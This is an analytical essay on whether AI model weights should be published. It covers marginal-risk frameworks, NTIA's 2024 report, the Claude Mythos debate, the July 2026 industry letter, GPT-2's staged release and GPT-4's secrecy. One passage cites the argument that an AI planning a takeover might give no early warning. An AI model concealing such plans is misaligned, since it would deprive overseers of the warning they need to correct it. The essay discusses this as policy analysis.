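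Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six did not fully cover the steps. They added that an incomplete study may still be right. A reader who forgets this could mistake missing evidence of risk for evidence that the risk is small. The framework doesn't settle how much evidence of danger should stop a release, weigh the risks against the benefits, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

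The definition doesn't cover acceleration. A laboratory that studies a published model to build a better one isn't misusing it, even if doing so speeds up the whole field. Kapoor and colleagues counted faster innovation and science as benefits of openness, and in a footnote they set aside an AI takeover as speculative. A finding of low marginal risk therefore wouldn't reassure someone who worries about Dr. Amoral.

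An analyst could make the same kind of comparison for acceleration, however, by naming a rival and estimating how long that rival would have taken to build an equally good model by itself. If the rival would have needed two months, the release saved it only that time and the cost of training, but if it would have needed two years, the release mattered a great deal.

### The American government's version

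In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments and published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. "Dual-use" here means that a model is large, broadly capable, and good enough at some tasks to pose a serious security risk.

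NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than each of the risks from closed models, from other technology, including smaller models, and from open models already in circulation. The notes to NTIA's *AI Model Weights* show that Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla, which all publish open models or software, were among the commenters who recommended a marginal test.

Comparing a new model with earlier open models has a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raised: small increases in risk can pass the test each time and still add up. NTIA recognized part of this problem, warning that it isn't wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist.

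Unlike Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA treated one form of acceleration as a risk. It devoted several pages to how "countries of concern" could catch up if their developers used American weights instead of paying to train their own models. These developers could spend the savings on other technology and learn from the models' design. NTIA noted that leading laboratories had already built models of similar ability on the architecture of Llama 2. It worried that access to American weights would undercut American controls on chip exports, since a country that downloads a finished model needs fewer chips to get the same result, but it considered the size of the effect unknown.

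NTIA mentioned race pressure only briefly, warning that open weights might let some developers ignore good safety practice and start "a race to the bottom". It never treated overall speed-up as a danger. It listed faster research and development as a benefit of open weights, and it objected to restrictions partly because they might stifle the field's growth. The report shows that the government looked into catch-up and found no reason to act, but it can't be cited to show the same for acceleration as a whole.

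NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, but did not rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, track how far open models lag behind closed ones, and prepare to act. NTIA acknowledged a weakness in this plan, which is that evidence of a danger may arrive only after a developer has released the model. Farahany gave her students a hypothetical example in which someone downloads a model in February, uses it to do harm in May, and is found out in June. Monitoring whether open weights help other countries catch up may be even harder, because American developers can't see what a foreign military does with weights on its own computers.

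### The alarm over Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and gave only a few partners access. Critics of open weights feared that somebody would publish an equally capable model before anyone had secured the world's important software against it. Nathan Lambert, a committed supporter of open models who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied that week with *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Interconnects later signed the July letter defending open models.

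Lambert objected that the alarm "conflates too many general unknowns" into a simple, broad policy. Nobody outside Anthropic knew exactly what Mythos could do, or how much of the threatened software people could fix in time. It was also unclear whether open models would keep up in the skills that matter for hacking. He thought critics were wrong to assume that the gap between open and closed models stays the same, and to treat a danger in one area as a reason to oppose open weights in general. So he was accusing them of confusing several questions about misuse with one another, rather than of confusing misuse with acceleration.

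One of his two main reasons for calm was that open models take 6 to 18 months to match what closed ones can do. He called this delay a blessing because it gives people time to watch what the leading systems do while leaving room for a useful open ecosystem. He expected the best open models to fall further behind in general ability, though he was less sure about coding, which developers can teach a model largely from public data.

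The other reason is cost. Lambert guessed that the leading closed models had 3 to 5 trillion parameters, against about 1 trillion for the largest open ones, and that Mythos was bigger still. Running a model with 8 trillion parameters might take around 100 specialised chips and cost $10,000 a day. He gave these figures to show his reasoning and asked readers not to treat them as fact. Far more people could download such a model than could afford to run it, so releasing a model like Mythos would strengthen the best attackers without "handing a nuke to every teenager".

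Open models lag behind closed ones, but the lag has not obviously been growing. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a chapter of the 2024 report, collects commenters' estimates ranging from about six months to a year and a half, similar to Lambert's two years later. Stability AI, which develops open models, told NTIA that the delay had fallen from about 28 months to eight or ten.

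Three months after Lambert's essay, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. That is almost three times as many as the largest open models he had described, and close to his guess for the leading closed ones. A larger model isn't necessarily more capable, and the security tester Zvi quoted was unimpressed with Kimi K3's hacking skills. This supports Lambert's advice to measure those skills separately, but it doesn't show that the gap between open and closed models will last.

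The cost argument is more convincing for teenagers than for organised criminals. At Lambert's price, a gang would pay about $20,000 to use the model for a weekend. The price is also likely to fall, since NTIA noted that newer models can match older ones with fewer parameters. But cost may also protect people in a way Lambert did not mention, because few users can run a huge model at home and most would rent computers or use a hosting company. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that companies that specialise in hosting models know which ones their customers are running, so they could help monitor misuse. A very large open model may therefore be easier to police than a small one.

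Lambert admitted that hacking might prove dangerous enough to make publishing some models morally grey. He asked for better measurements of open models' hacking skills and an independent check on how much Mythos was helping defenders. If open models kept up and defences were weak, he favoured monitoring, and perhaps regulating, particular abilities.

Neither the lag nor the cost would reassure somebody worried about acceleration. A national laboratory can easily afford $10,000 a day, and a lead of 6 to 18 months is what a person worried about catch-up wants to protect. Lambert was answering people who feared hackers, so his reply doesn't address the fear that a rival government will catch up. He turned to national rivalry only at the end, arguing that a country that bans open models loses its influence over them and another country becomes the centre of the technology.

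### The letter of July 2026

This concern about national influence was the main theme of the companies' letter defending open weights, published on 24 July 2026 while Washington was considering restrictions. Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share the letter and oppose a potential ban. Microsoft's copy (2026) shows that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX.

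The number of signatures on the letter mostly shows how many businesses expect to gain from open models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) argued that self-interest had taken over the debate on all sides. A market of many small builders also protects Nvidia, because none of them is big enough to design its own chips. The high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on people paying for closed models, but OpenAI still signed the letter. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, included academics like himself in his criticism because they need open models for their research.

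The signatories compared AI with open-source software, which began as a challenge to companies that kept their code secret and now supports most of the internet. They argued that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They added that customers can keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but thought a ban would be the wrong response.

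The letter asks policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also defends distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique, and asks the government to deal with unlawful copying through narrower legal and commercial measures. The passage on distillation is the closest the letter comes to addressing the catch-up worry.

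The signatories wanted safeguards to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". This standard is demanding but workable for fraud or hacking. It hardly works for acceleration because, as Alexander argued, an AI planning a takeover might give no early warning. The letter does not discuss this possibility.

### Helping defenders and outside researchers

Attackers already use advanced AI, so the letter concludes that defenders need models of comparable ability to simulate attacks and repair weak points first. Open weights are especially useful to a hospital or bank that has to keep its data in-house. NTIA gave the example of Security-BERT, a tool for detecting attacks built from an open model. Kapoor and colleagues thought defenders had a further advantage because they can see activity across their own systems and use AI to analyse it very quickly.

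This argument directly answers the misuse rationale, at least for hacking. Its strength depends on what attackers could use without the release. If they already have an equally good model, publishing another mainly helps defenders who could not get one. But if the new model is much better than anything attackers can use, giving defenders private access first may be wiser, though the company then decides who counts as a defender. Lambert thought it untenable to depend on a single private company for the security of essential infrastructure. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because protecting a population from a new disease takes longer than fixing software.

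Some supporters of openness argue that closed models protect people less than their makers claim. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, pointed out that a company can cut off only its own customers, and said that the people Amodei fears "were never customers". Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter. But some of these people were customers. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign governments who were using ChatGPT, which it could do because it hosted the model. Krikorian's stronger argument is that several makers of leading open models are outside Washington's reach, so an American ban would leave their weights available to everyone.

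Outside researchers may also help address the worry about acceleration. If the danger is that powerful AI will arrive before people can make it safe, more safety research would help them use the remaining time better. NTIA credited Llama 2 with enabling research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. But the method makes models more useful as well as better behaved, and better products attract customers and investment, so this research may also speed up AI development.

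NTIA also listed research on efficiency and capability among the work that open weights make possible. So the argument answers an acceleration worry only if openness helps safety research more than it helps everything else, and NTIA gave no measurement of this. Bostrom had guessed that openness helps safety research less, because safety research was already fairly open. Some research also needs more than the weights. Finding out where a model's biases came from requires the training data, which developers of open models often withhold.

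### Keeping power out of a few hands

If a few companies controlled all the most capable models, they would decide what those models may say and who can use them. They could raise prices or cut off a startup that competed with them. A flaw in one popular model would also affect everyone who relied on it. Kapoor and colleagues compared this with Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that created security risks around the world because so many machines had similar chips. People can adapt open models to different purposes and keep using them whatever the original developer decides.

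Fear of a monopoly is a reason to accept some risk of misuse, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Someone can fear a monopoly and still think that a particular model would help criminals. Wide access does answer the worry about misuse when people fear it from the company itself, or from a government that controls the company. Altman similarly hoped in 2015 that many AIs would contain the occasional bad actor.

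This argument can strengthen the worry about acceleration. The signatories of the July letter asked for policies that keep "the frontier plural", but Bostrom thought a crowded frontier would tempt developers to skip safety work. The two sides can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a monopoly or a race is more dangerous.

Open weights may do less than either side expects to break up power at the frontier or to add competitors to a race there. Renting enough computing power to train the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, according to Kapoor and colleagues, who doubted that open weights would do much to reduce concentration among chipmakers and cloud companies. NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to change the market for the most advanced models substantially, although they could increase competition among the products built on them. It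 also warned that they might make the market look more diverse than it is.

Krikorian argued that power is moving to the software around the model. One developer can build a telephone scam and another a nurse's advice line with the same open model, and the difference lies in the software that connects the model to data and tools. If the big companies own that software, their customers can become dependent on them even if the weights are open.

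Artzi raised the problem of who pays to train open models, which open-source software never had on the same scale. Volunteers can contribute labour, but training a model also requires expensive hardware and energy. Some closed companies allege that open developers rely on distilling closed models, though Artzi noted that other people dispute this. If the allegation is true, open developers depend partly on the companies they hope to replace.

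### Speed as a benefit

Huang wrote that open models "accelerate innovation and diffusion". The letter's signatories praised competition for spurring innovation and lowering costs, and Farahany gave her students "innovation acceleration" as an argument for openness. Meta has made a similar case for its Llama models. The strongest form of the argument is that useful discoveries come sooner when thousands of people can experiment with a model than when a few companies choose the experiments. Bostrom acknowledged that people now alive would also get the benefits sooner.

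People who defend open release because it speeds up innovation can agree with those who want to slow AI down that release accelerates progress, and disagree only about whether this is bad. Their argument doesn't address misuse, since faster innovation does not help the victim of a fraud.

But diffusion is different from frontier progress, so the argument is a smaller concession than the word "accelerate" suggests. A factory that starts using an existing open model to schedule repairs has spread AI more widely without making the best models any better. Much of the letter is about diffusion. It recommends saving the most powerful models for the hardest problems and using cheap, specialised ones elsewhere. A person who fears overall speed-up could welcome such uses, unless the money and attention they bring also speed up the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues suggested that open models might improve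 more slowly than closed ones because their developers generally don't see how people use them and so have less to learn from. The policy writer Dean Ball even argues that open weights slow AI down.

The claim about national leadership differs in accepting that it matters who is ahead. The signatories warned that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", and Lambert had made a similar point in April. This is a relevant reply to people worried about catch-up, since both sides want America to lead, but they disagree about what leading means. Krikorian described Washington as betting on control and Beijing as betting on getting its technology adopted as widely as possible. Publishing models helps if leadership means that other countries build on them, but if it means having the most capable system and keeping it from rivals, publishing the weights gives that advantage away. Amodei was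 worried about the second kind of leadership when he replied to the letter.

NTIA's report contains both views. The agency hoped that free American models would discourage foreign governments from building their own and so extend American influence. It also feared that countries of concern would use the same models to save money and build up their armed forces. The hope was mostly about friendly and developing countries and the fear about hostile ones, so they don't contradict each other. But both groups can download a publicly released model. A government that cares about the difference would have to consider which countries would otherwise build their own model, and what each would do with the money it saved.

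In Farahany's class material, the brief for restriction combines bioweapons with foreign adversaries. The reply is that Chinese researchers downloaded Llama, built DeepSeek from it and made it better than the original, and that restriction had therefore turned American AI into training data for competitors. This reply does not address bioweapons, and it supports restriction on the question of adversaries, because in Farahany's account the competitors gained from a model that Meta had released.

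## GPT-2 in 2019: was the worry this model or the ones to come?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and said it would withhold the full version. Its staff had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening passage in a similar style. When they gave it two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news story with a named biologist, his university and a hidden valley. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable.

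OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing (emails that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI therefore published a technical paper, the code for generating text, and a model less than a tenth of the full size. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

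This is a misuse rationale, but the announcement also gave a reason that did not depend on how people might use GPT-2. The staff called the decision an experiment and admitted they were "not sure that it is the right decision today". They argued that AI researchers would eventually need rules for risky publications, as biologists and computer-security researchers already did, and hoped that GPT-2 would serve as a case study. Proving GPT-2 harmless would have answered the worry about spam and fake news, but OpenAI could still have wanted practice in handling risky publications.

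### The Charter

The announcement quoted a sentence from the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles. Clark (2018), who worked on policy at OpenAI, attached the Charter to his April 2018 testimony to Congress and described it as recently published. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in the future. The Charter did not specify whether these concerns were about criminals, careless developers or both.

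Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing AGI could become a competitive race that left no time for safety precautions. To prevent this, it promised that if a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It would typically do this once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It also said it had to stay at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence.

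OpenAI's Charter listed race pressure as a worry ten months before GPT-2. But it did not propose secrecy as the solution, and the GPT-2 announcement quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing without the one about races. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) later set out a new list of commitments for the company, and Euronews (2026) reported that the list does not mention stepping aside for another project.

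### The discussion inside the laboratory

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, gives the best account of how OpenAI reached its decision. It is based on 42 interviews with people in AI research. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him that the staff spent much of 2018 playing with early versions of GPT-2. They asked one another whether to worry about "deep fakes for text", and nobody was sure. Some people urged Cameron not to release the model before the American elections that November.

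The model kept improving as training continued. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used GPT-2 on his laptop in an airport to write fake news about Brexit and the British prime minister, Theresa May. He sent samples to his colleagues, telling them which were first attempts so that nobody would think he had picked the best, and the samples alarmed them.

Cameron also described the decision as symbolic. He expected AI progress to accelerate, and said that if researchers did not start changing their publishing habits while the change still looked like a joke, they would not be ready five years later, when it would be very important. Another member of the policy team agreed that there was "some symbolism" in the decision. GPT-2 also gave them a chance to act on publication norms. A colleague who had helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2018 report that asked whether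 researchers should sometimes delay publication, told Shevlane that acting on such norms was harder than talking about them.

These recollections come from people defending their own decision after they knew how the public had reacted. But the recollections agree with the announcement, which mentioned both misuse and the need to prepare for later models. The staff may also have disagreed about which mattered more. The Brexit stories could have frightened one of them, while another thought GPT-2 was a fairly safe model to practise on.

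Shevlane gives another reason why OpenAI focused on the weights. He argues that people who want to control research usually first ask which parts they can control, then treat those parts as the source of the risk. A laboratory can fairly easily keep a file of weights on its own computers, but it can hardly stop other researchers from having the same idea.

### Was OpenAI trying to slow anyone down?

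Acceleration played no documented part in the decision. OpenAI announced the four versions of GPT-2 one by one during 2019, and it did not say in any of those announcements that it was withholding the model to slow down AI or hold back a rival. Nobody in Shevlane's account of the months before the decision mentions such an aim either.

One sentence in the February announcement could mislead a reader who saw it alone. The staff wrote that nobody could control research on generating text, images and sound "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole", because the methods behind these systems are central to AI research. In context, they were describing the slowdown as a consequence that makes control difficult, and they did not say they wanted it.

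OpenAI's choice of what to publish also fits a worry about misuse better than one about acceleration. The technical paper showed other laboratories that an existing kind of model improves a great deal if its developers make it ten times larger and train it on ten times as much data. A company trying to hold back its competitors would have had good reason to keep this secret. The weights, by contrast, mattered most to people who could not afford to train such a model themselves. This evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI also withheld the training data and code, which would have saved a competing laboratory some work.

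The strongest reason to suspect an unstated motive is that Sutskever, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, had warned in his 2016 email that openness could help an unscrupulous builder. But the email shows only that he had this worry three years earlier.

Competition affected the timing of OpenAI's announcement. In January 2019 Google researchers published a blog post about a similar model, Transformer-XL, and mentioned that it might be able to generate realistic long articles. According to Cameron, he and his colleagues expected Google to release its work in the ordinary way, so they wanted to start the public discussion first and influence how people thought about it. A staged release would also have achieved little if another company had already published an equally good model. OpenAI was in a kind of race to announce its cautious release before Google published a comparable model, but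 it was not trying to slow Google down.

### Nine months of evidence

In May 2019 OpenAI switched to a staged release. Its February and May announcements listed the two smaller models at 117 and 345 million parameters, figures it later corrected to 124 and 355 million. The credibility scores below come from a survey by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, whom OpenAI had allowed to study the unpublished versions.

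| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its news stories, out of 10 | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported | Larger versions could produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Many others could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | Findings from partners, or misuse of this version, could still change the plan |
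| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | The full model is only slightly more convincing than the August version |

In an earlier experiment, Kreps and McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had it write 20 continuations, and chose the three or four most readable. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. For the survey in the table, Kreps and McCain had a program choose the continuations, which is closer to what a spammer would do. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that many readers noticed mistakes in the stories but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

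OpenAI's other partners showed that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings, and found that it could then write consistent propaganda for each. The result did not show that extremists would use it, since they can write propaganda themselves.

Software could recognise GPT-2's writing, but not reliably enough for a website to use. A simple detector identified text from the smallest model with 88% accuracy and text from the largest with only 74%. OpenAI built a better one with about 95% accuracy, but in August it had estimated that a website would need 99.9% to 99.99%. On a website with a million human posts a day, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of them would make 50,000 false accusations daily, and one that wrongly flagged 0.1% would make 1,000.

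To look for real misuse, Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential offenders into three groups: people with few skills, people who can program well enough to build a spam tool, and well-funded professionals such as state hackers. They then watched websites and forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They saw some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, mostly from people who understood little about the technology. They thought media attention had prompted this talk, which had declined by mid-May. They found no code, documentation or instances of misuse. In November OpenAI summarised this as "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

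This finding supports the November release only weakly, because OpenAI could monitor only public discussions. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Most of the team worked for OpenAI, so the company was largely assessing its own decision. The public also had only the smaller versions during this monitoring, so the results could mean either that GPT-2 was never very dangerous or that holding back the best version had helped.

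By November the misuse case for waiting was weak. Other developers had published larger language models since August, and OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its original schedule to give the AI community a test case of a complete staged release. Practice for the future had been a secondary theme in the February announcement, but in the last months it became the main reason for withholding the full model.

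### Was GPT-2 dangerous?

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics in the field were mostly critical. Many thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to get attention. Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, was worried himself. He told The Verge that such technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with reasonable-sounding prose that nobody could filter.

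Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019) made the fullest case that OpenAI had misjudged the danger. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. People who know about Photoshop are harder to fool, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. Stalin could fool people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few knew that photographs could be doctored. Zhang concluded that the best defence against fake text was to let everyone see what the technology could do.

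He also thought that GPT-2 wrote too badly for anyone to misuse it directly. In the unicorn story, for example, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. After publication, he acknowledged that he had linked to the wrong page of samples, and that GPT-2's unselected output was closer in quality to the showcased samples than he had thought. The Cornell survey also weakens his point, since readers tend to forgive this sort of mistake.

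Zhang's comparison with Photoshop would reassure a reader who fears being taken in by one false story, but not a forum moderator facing thousands of fake comments. In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Eric Zelikman worried most about astroturfing, which means faking widespread public support. In the American debate over net neutrality, somebody had submitted masses of fake comments, and people noticed because the comments were nearly identical. With GPT-2, one person could produce thousands of comments that all differed. A reader who knows this still can't tell which comments are real, and may end up distrusting everyone.

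Zhang and Zelikman were both discussing misuse, but Zhang also argued that openness had allowed AI research to advance very quickly and that withholding models would harm its progress. This is a reason to publish only if faster progress is good. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to slow down AI, Zhang's argument would have been a reason to expect the policy to work.

### Would secrecy achieve anything?

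Other critics were willing to suppose that GPT-2 was dangerous but doubted that withholding it would help. Shevlane found that researchers who opposed restrictions usually responded this way. They spent little time arguing that AI was safe and much more arguing that nobody could control it because others would soon build the same thing.

OpenAI had conceded from the start that other researchers could reproduce its results, and hoped only to limit how many would and gain time for discussion. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced them. Vanya Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan of Brown University published a similar model, partly to show how easy it was, and the chipmaker Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Replication weakens the misuse case for withholding a model because publishing the original then adds less risk. It still adds some, since downloading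 a model takes far less skill and money than training one. Zelikman thought the governments and large companies with the most to gain from GPT-2 could build their own versions anyway, so withholding it would mainly hinder weaker groups.

Some laboratories followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of Grover, a model that writes fake news, and Hugging Face decided not to publish its large model. But OpenAI couldn't prevent a determined group from publishing.

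Cohen objected instead that secrecy slows research on countermeasures more than it slows copying. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes him as saying that large language models are the best tools for detecting the text they generate. This argument concerns misuse directly, and OpenAI's results partly contradict it. The company's best detector was based on RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text, and it did better than one based on a version of GPT-2 of comparable size.

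Cohen's wider point still holds, however. Detectors trained on text from small models did badly on text from larger ones, so outside researchers needed at least samples from the full model. In May, OpenAI published about 250,000 samples from each version. It also gave four research organisations access to the larger models, though only after lengthy negotiations. Defenders could therefore get much of what they needed without a public release, but OpenAI decided which of them could use the model itself.

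### Was it publicity?

In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, examined the charge that OpenAI wanted headlines. He pointed out that it had given journalists early access to the model and that wide coverage could bring a nonprofit more donations. He concluded that outsiders couldn't know the primary motive, but he found the staff's concern easy to believe because he knew many of them. The interviews in Shevlane's thesis show that staff did want attention, because they hoped to change how researchers published and to influence the public discussion before Google joined it. That doesn't show that they were insincere about misuse or mainly wanted money.

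Even if the charge were true, both reasons for withholding GPT-2 would still stand, because a company can exaggerate a real danger. Lowe mainly argued that AI researchers needed common standards for publishing risky work, whatever OpenAI's motives were and whether or not GPT-2 deserved such caution. His reasoning is close to Cameron's.

If Solaiman and colleagues were right that media attention had prompted the talk of misuse, the publicity worked against the aim of preventing it. A laboratory that announces a dangerous model to warn the public also advertises it to people who might want to misuse it.

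### An arms race caused by secrecy

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected to the precedent that withholding GPT-2 would set. Companies already have commercial reasons to keep their data and code secret, and EFF argued that the custom of open publication creates social pressure to share them. If a respected laboratory broke with the custom in the name of safety, others might decide that secrecy was acceptable, and research would come to resemble "an arms race between corporate giants" rather than a collaboration.

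EFF's argument is about a race, but it counts against withholding. Bostrom had argued almost the opposite three years earlier, that openness would bring more competitors close to the leader and tempt them to neglect safety. Both claims could be true, because secrecy could make laboratories less cooperative and also widen the gaps between them. Neither EFF nor Bostrom measured which effect was larger. EFF also meant something slightly different by a race. It worried about the loss of shared research and did not argue that the companies would take less care.

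OpenAI could not answer this objection with evidence about spam and forgeries. Cameron wanted to set the same precedent that EFF feared, and they disagreed about whether more cautious publishing would make the world safer or just more closed.

EFF also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and waits for a repair before publishing it. But nobody can repair society's vulnerability to fake text, and in February OpenAI had set no date for releasing the full model. OpenAI partly answered the complaint about the date with its staged release and the publication of the full model in November. The complaint about repair remained, since a delay gives people time to become more sceptical but doesn't fix the vulnerability as a software patch would.

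### The student who copied GPT-2

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, was one of the people who tried to reproduce the full model. Google gave him free computing time through a programme for researchers, and he spent about 200 hours and between €600 and €800 of his own money on the project. He then announced that he would publish his copy on 1 July 2019, explained his reasons at length, and invited people to change his mind.

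OpenAI quickly contacted Leahy, who spent an hour talking to Clark and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. He came away better informed but still intending to publish his model. A later conversation with Buck Shlegeris of MIRI persuaded him to keep it private. In a second post, Leahy explained that the issue was larger than GPT-2, because someday a researcher would create something truly dangerous and the field would need accepted safety habits before then. Being first to publish helps researchers' careers and companies' market share, so a researcher who delays out of caution is at a disadvantage. Leahy wanted the field to respect such delays even when the concern turned out to be mistaken. Otherwise, he expected researchers to compete by taking fewer and fewer precautions.

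Leahy's copy turned out to be poor. In an *Addendum*, he compared it with GPT-2 on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text. On LAMBADA, in which a model has to guess the last word of a long passage, he reported a score of 8.63 for GPT-2 and 109.47 for his copy (lower is better). The best published result before GPT-2 was 99, so his copy did worse on this test than the best earlier model. He blamed mistakes in his training setup, and thought his model less dangerous than even the small version that OpenAI had already published.

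Leahy still didn't release his model. One reason was that somebody might save computing power by using it as the starting point for a better one. This could be a worry about misuse if the better model would help spammers, but the harm would come through helping a developer build faster, so testing what Leahy's model could write would not have revealed that risk. His other reason was that publishing the model would undermine his own argument for restraint.

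That second reason concerned norms, so showing that the model was harmless could not refute it. Leahy suspected that publishing the model would have some small effect, but thought it would undermine his message either way. Some online commenters dismissed his decision as purely symbolic and suspected that he had enjoyed being taken seriously by important people. They may have been right about his feelings, but he intended the decision as a symbol. A critic would have to argue instead that the habit of delaying release would not spread, that it would do more harm than good, or that researchers could learn it when a dangerous model arrived.

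Some evidence supports the first of these objections. Shevlane reviewed GPT-2 and two later attempts to control the publication of AI research, and reports minor successes but slow progress overall. Leahy later helped found EleutherAI, which published open-weight models, and then Conjecture, the company with the strict rules about sharing ideas.

### GPT-4 and the return of competition

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld a different kind of information. Its technical report left out the model's size, design, training data and training method, and the computing power used to train it. In a single sentence, OpenAI cited both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as its reasons.

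By then OpenAI sold access to its models, so it had an obvious commercial reason to keep its methods from competitors. Sutskever told The Verge that month that competition was a more important reason than safety at the time, but that safety would matter more as the models became more powerful. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past. His safety concern was that it would eventually be easy for someone to do great harm with such models if they wanted to. That is a concern about misuse, whereas his 2016 email was about an unsafe AI that its builder could not control.

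Misuse is a rather poor reason for hiding a training method. A fraudster who wants GPT-4 to write a convincing email needs an account, and gains nothing by knowing how many parameters the model has. Secrecy about methods mainly hinders people who could build a similar model, such as rival companies and perhaps a hostile government with its own computers. OpenAI had done roughly the reverse with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the main lesson about how to build the model and withholding the finished model.

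Unlike the GPT-2 announcement, the GPT-4 report discussed acceleration. OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about racing between developers and a resulting decline in safety standards, and that it had asked forecasters how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect the pace of AI development. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly would reduce acceleration. OpenAI launched GPT-4 the same month it published the report. By then the company had documented its concern about acceleration, but it gave competition and safety as its reasons for secrecy, and it is unclear how far either referred to racing.

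In 2019, EFF predicted that laboratories would publish less, and OpenAI, at least, did. The GPT-2 decision may have made this easier to defend, but commercial pressure would probably have led OpenAI to publish less anyway.

### What GPT-2 proves now

Clark, who had left OpenAI and joined Anthropic, reconsidered the GPT-2 decision in a 2024 essay. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes him as saying that well-founded forecasts about AI will eventually come true, but that people have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and with how much damage. Clark considered this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policies. He also warned that governments rarely give up power once they have it. He still supported one recommendation from the 2019 announcement, that governments should systematically monitor what AI systems can do and how they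 spread through society.

His warning applies most strongly to the precedent. People could check within months whether GPT-2 was being used for spam, but a policy that prepares for later models depends on a forecast about them. Cameron had guessed that changes in publishing would become very important within about five years. Five years after the announcement, according to Willison, anyone could train a model as good as GPT-2 for around $20, and much larger models were freely available. In 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with nearly 1,900 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

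Some supporters of open weights take this history as a reason to discount later alarms, including the one over Claude Mythos. The failure to find misuse of GPT-2 is some evidence that laboratories overestimate the danger of their own models. It is only weak evidence about whether a particular later model is dangerous, because GPT-2 could write plausible paragraphs but could not break into a computer. It is no evidence about acceleration, because OpenAI never claimed that withholding GPT-2 would slow anyone down.

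## Llama: does "the information is already public" answer the objection?

Four years after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, Meta tried to give researchers a strong language model without giving it to everybody. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. Academics, industrial laboratories, and people in government and civil society could apply for the weights, and Meta reviewed each application individually. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explains that these terms were meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Meta wanted to share the models because few researchers could afford to run such systems, which was slowing work on bias and false statements.

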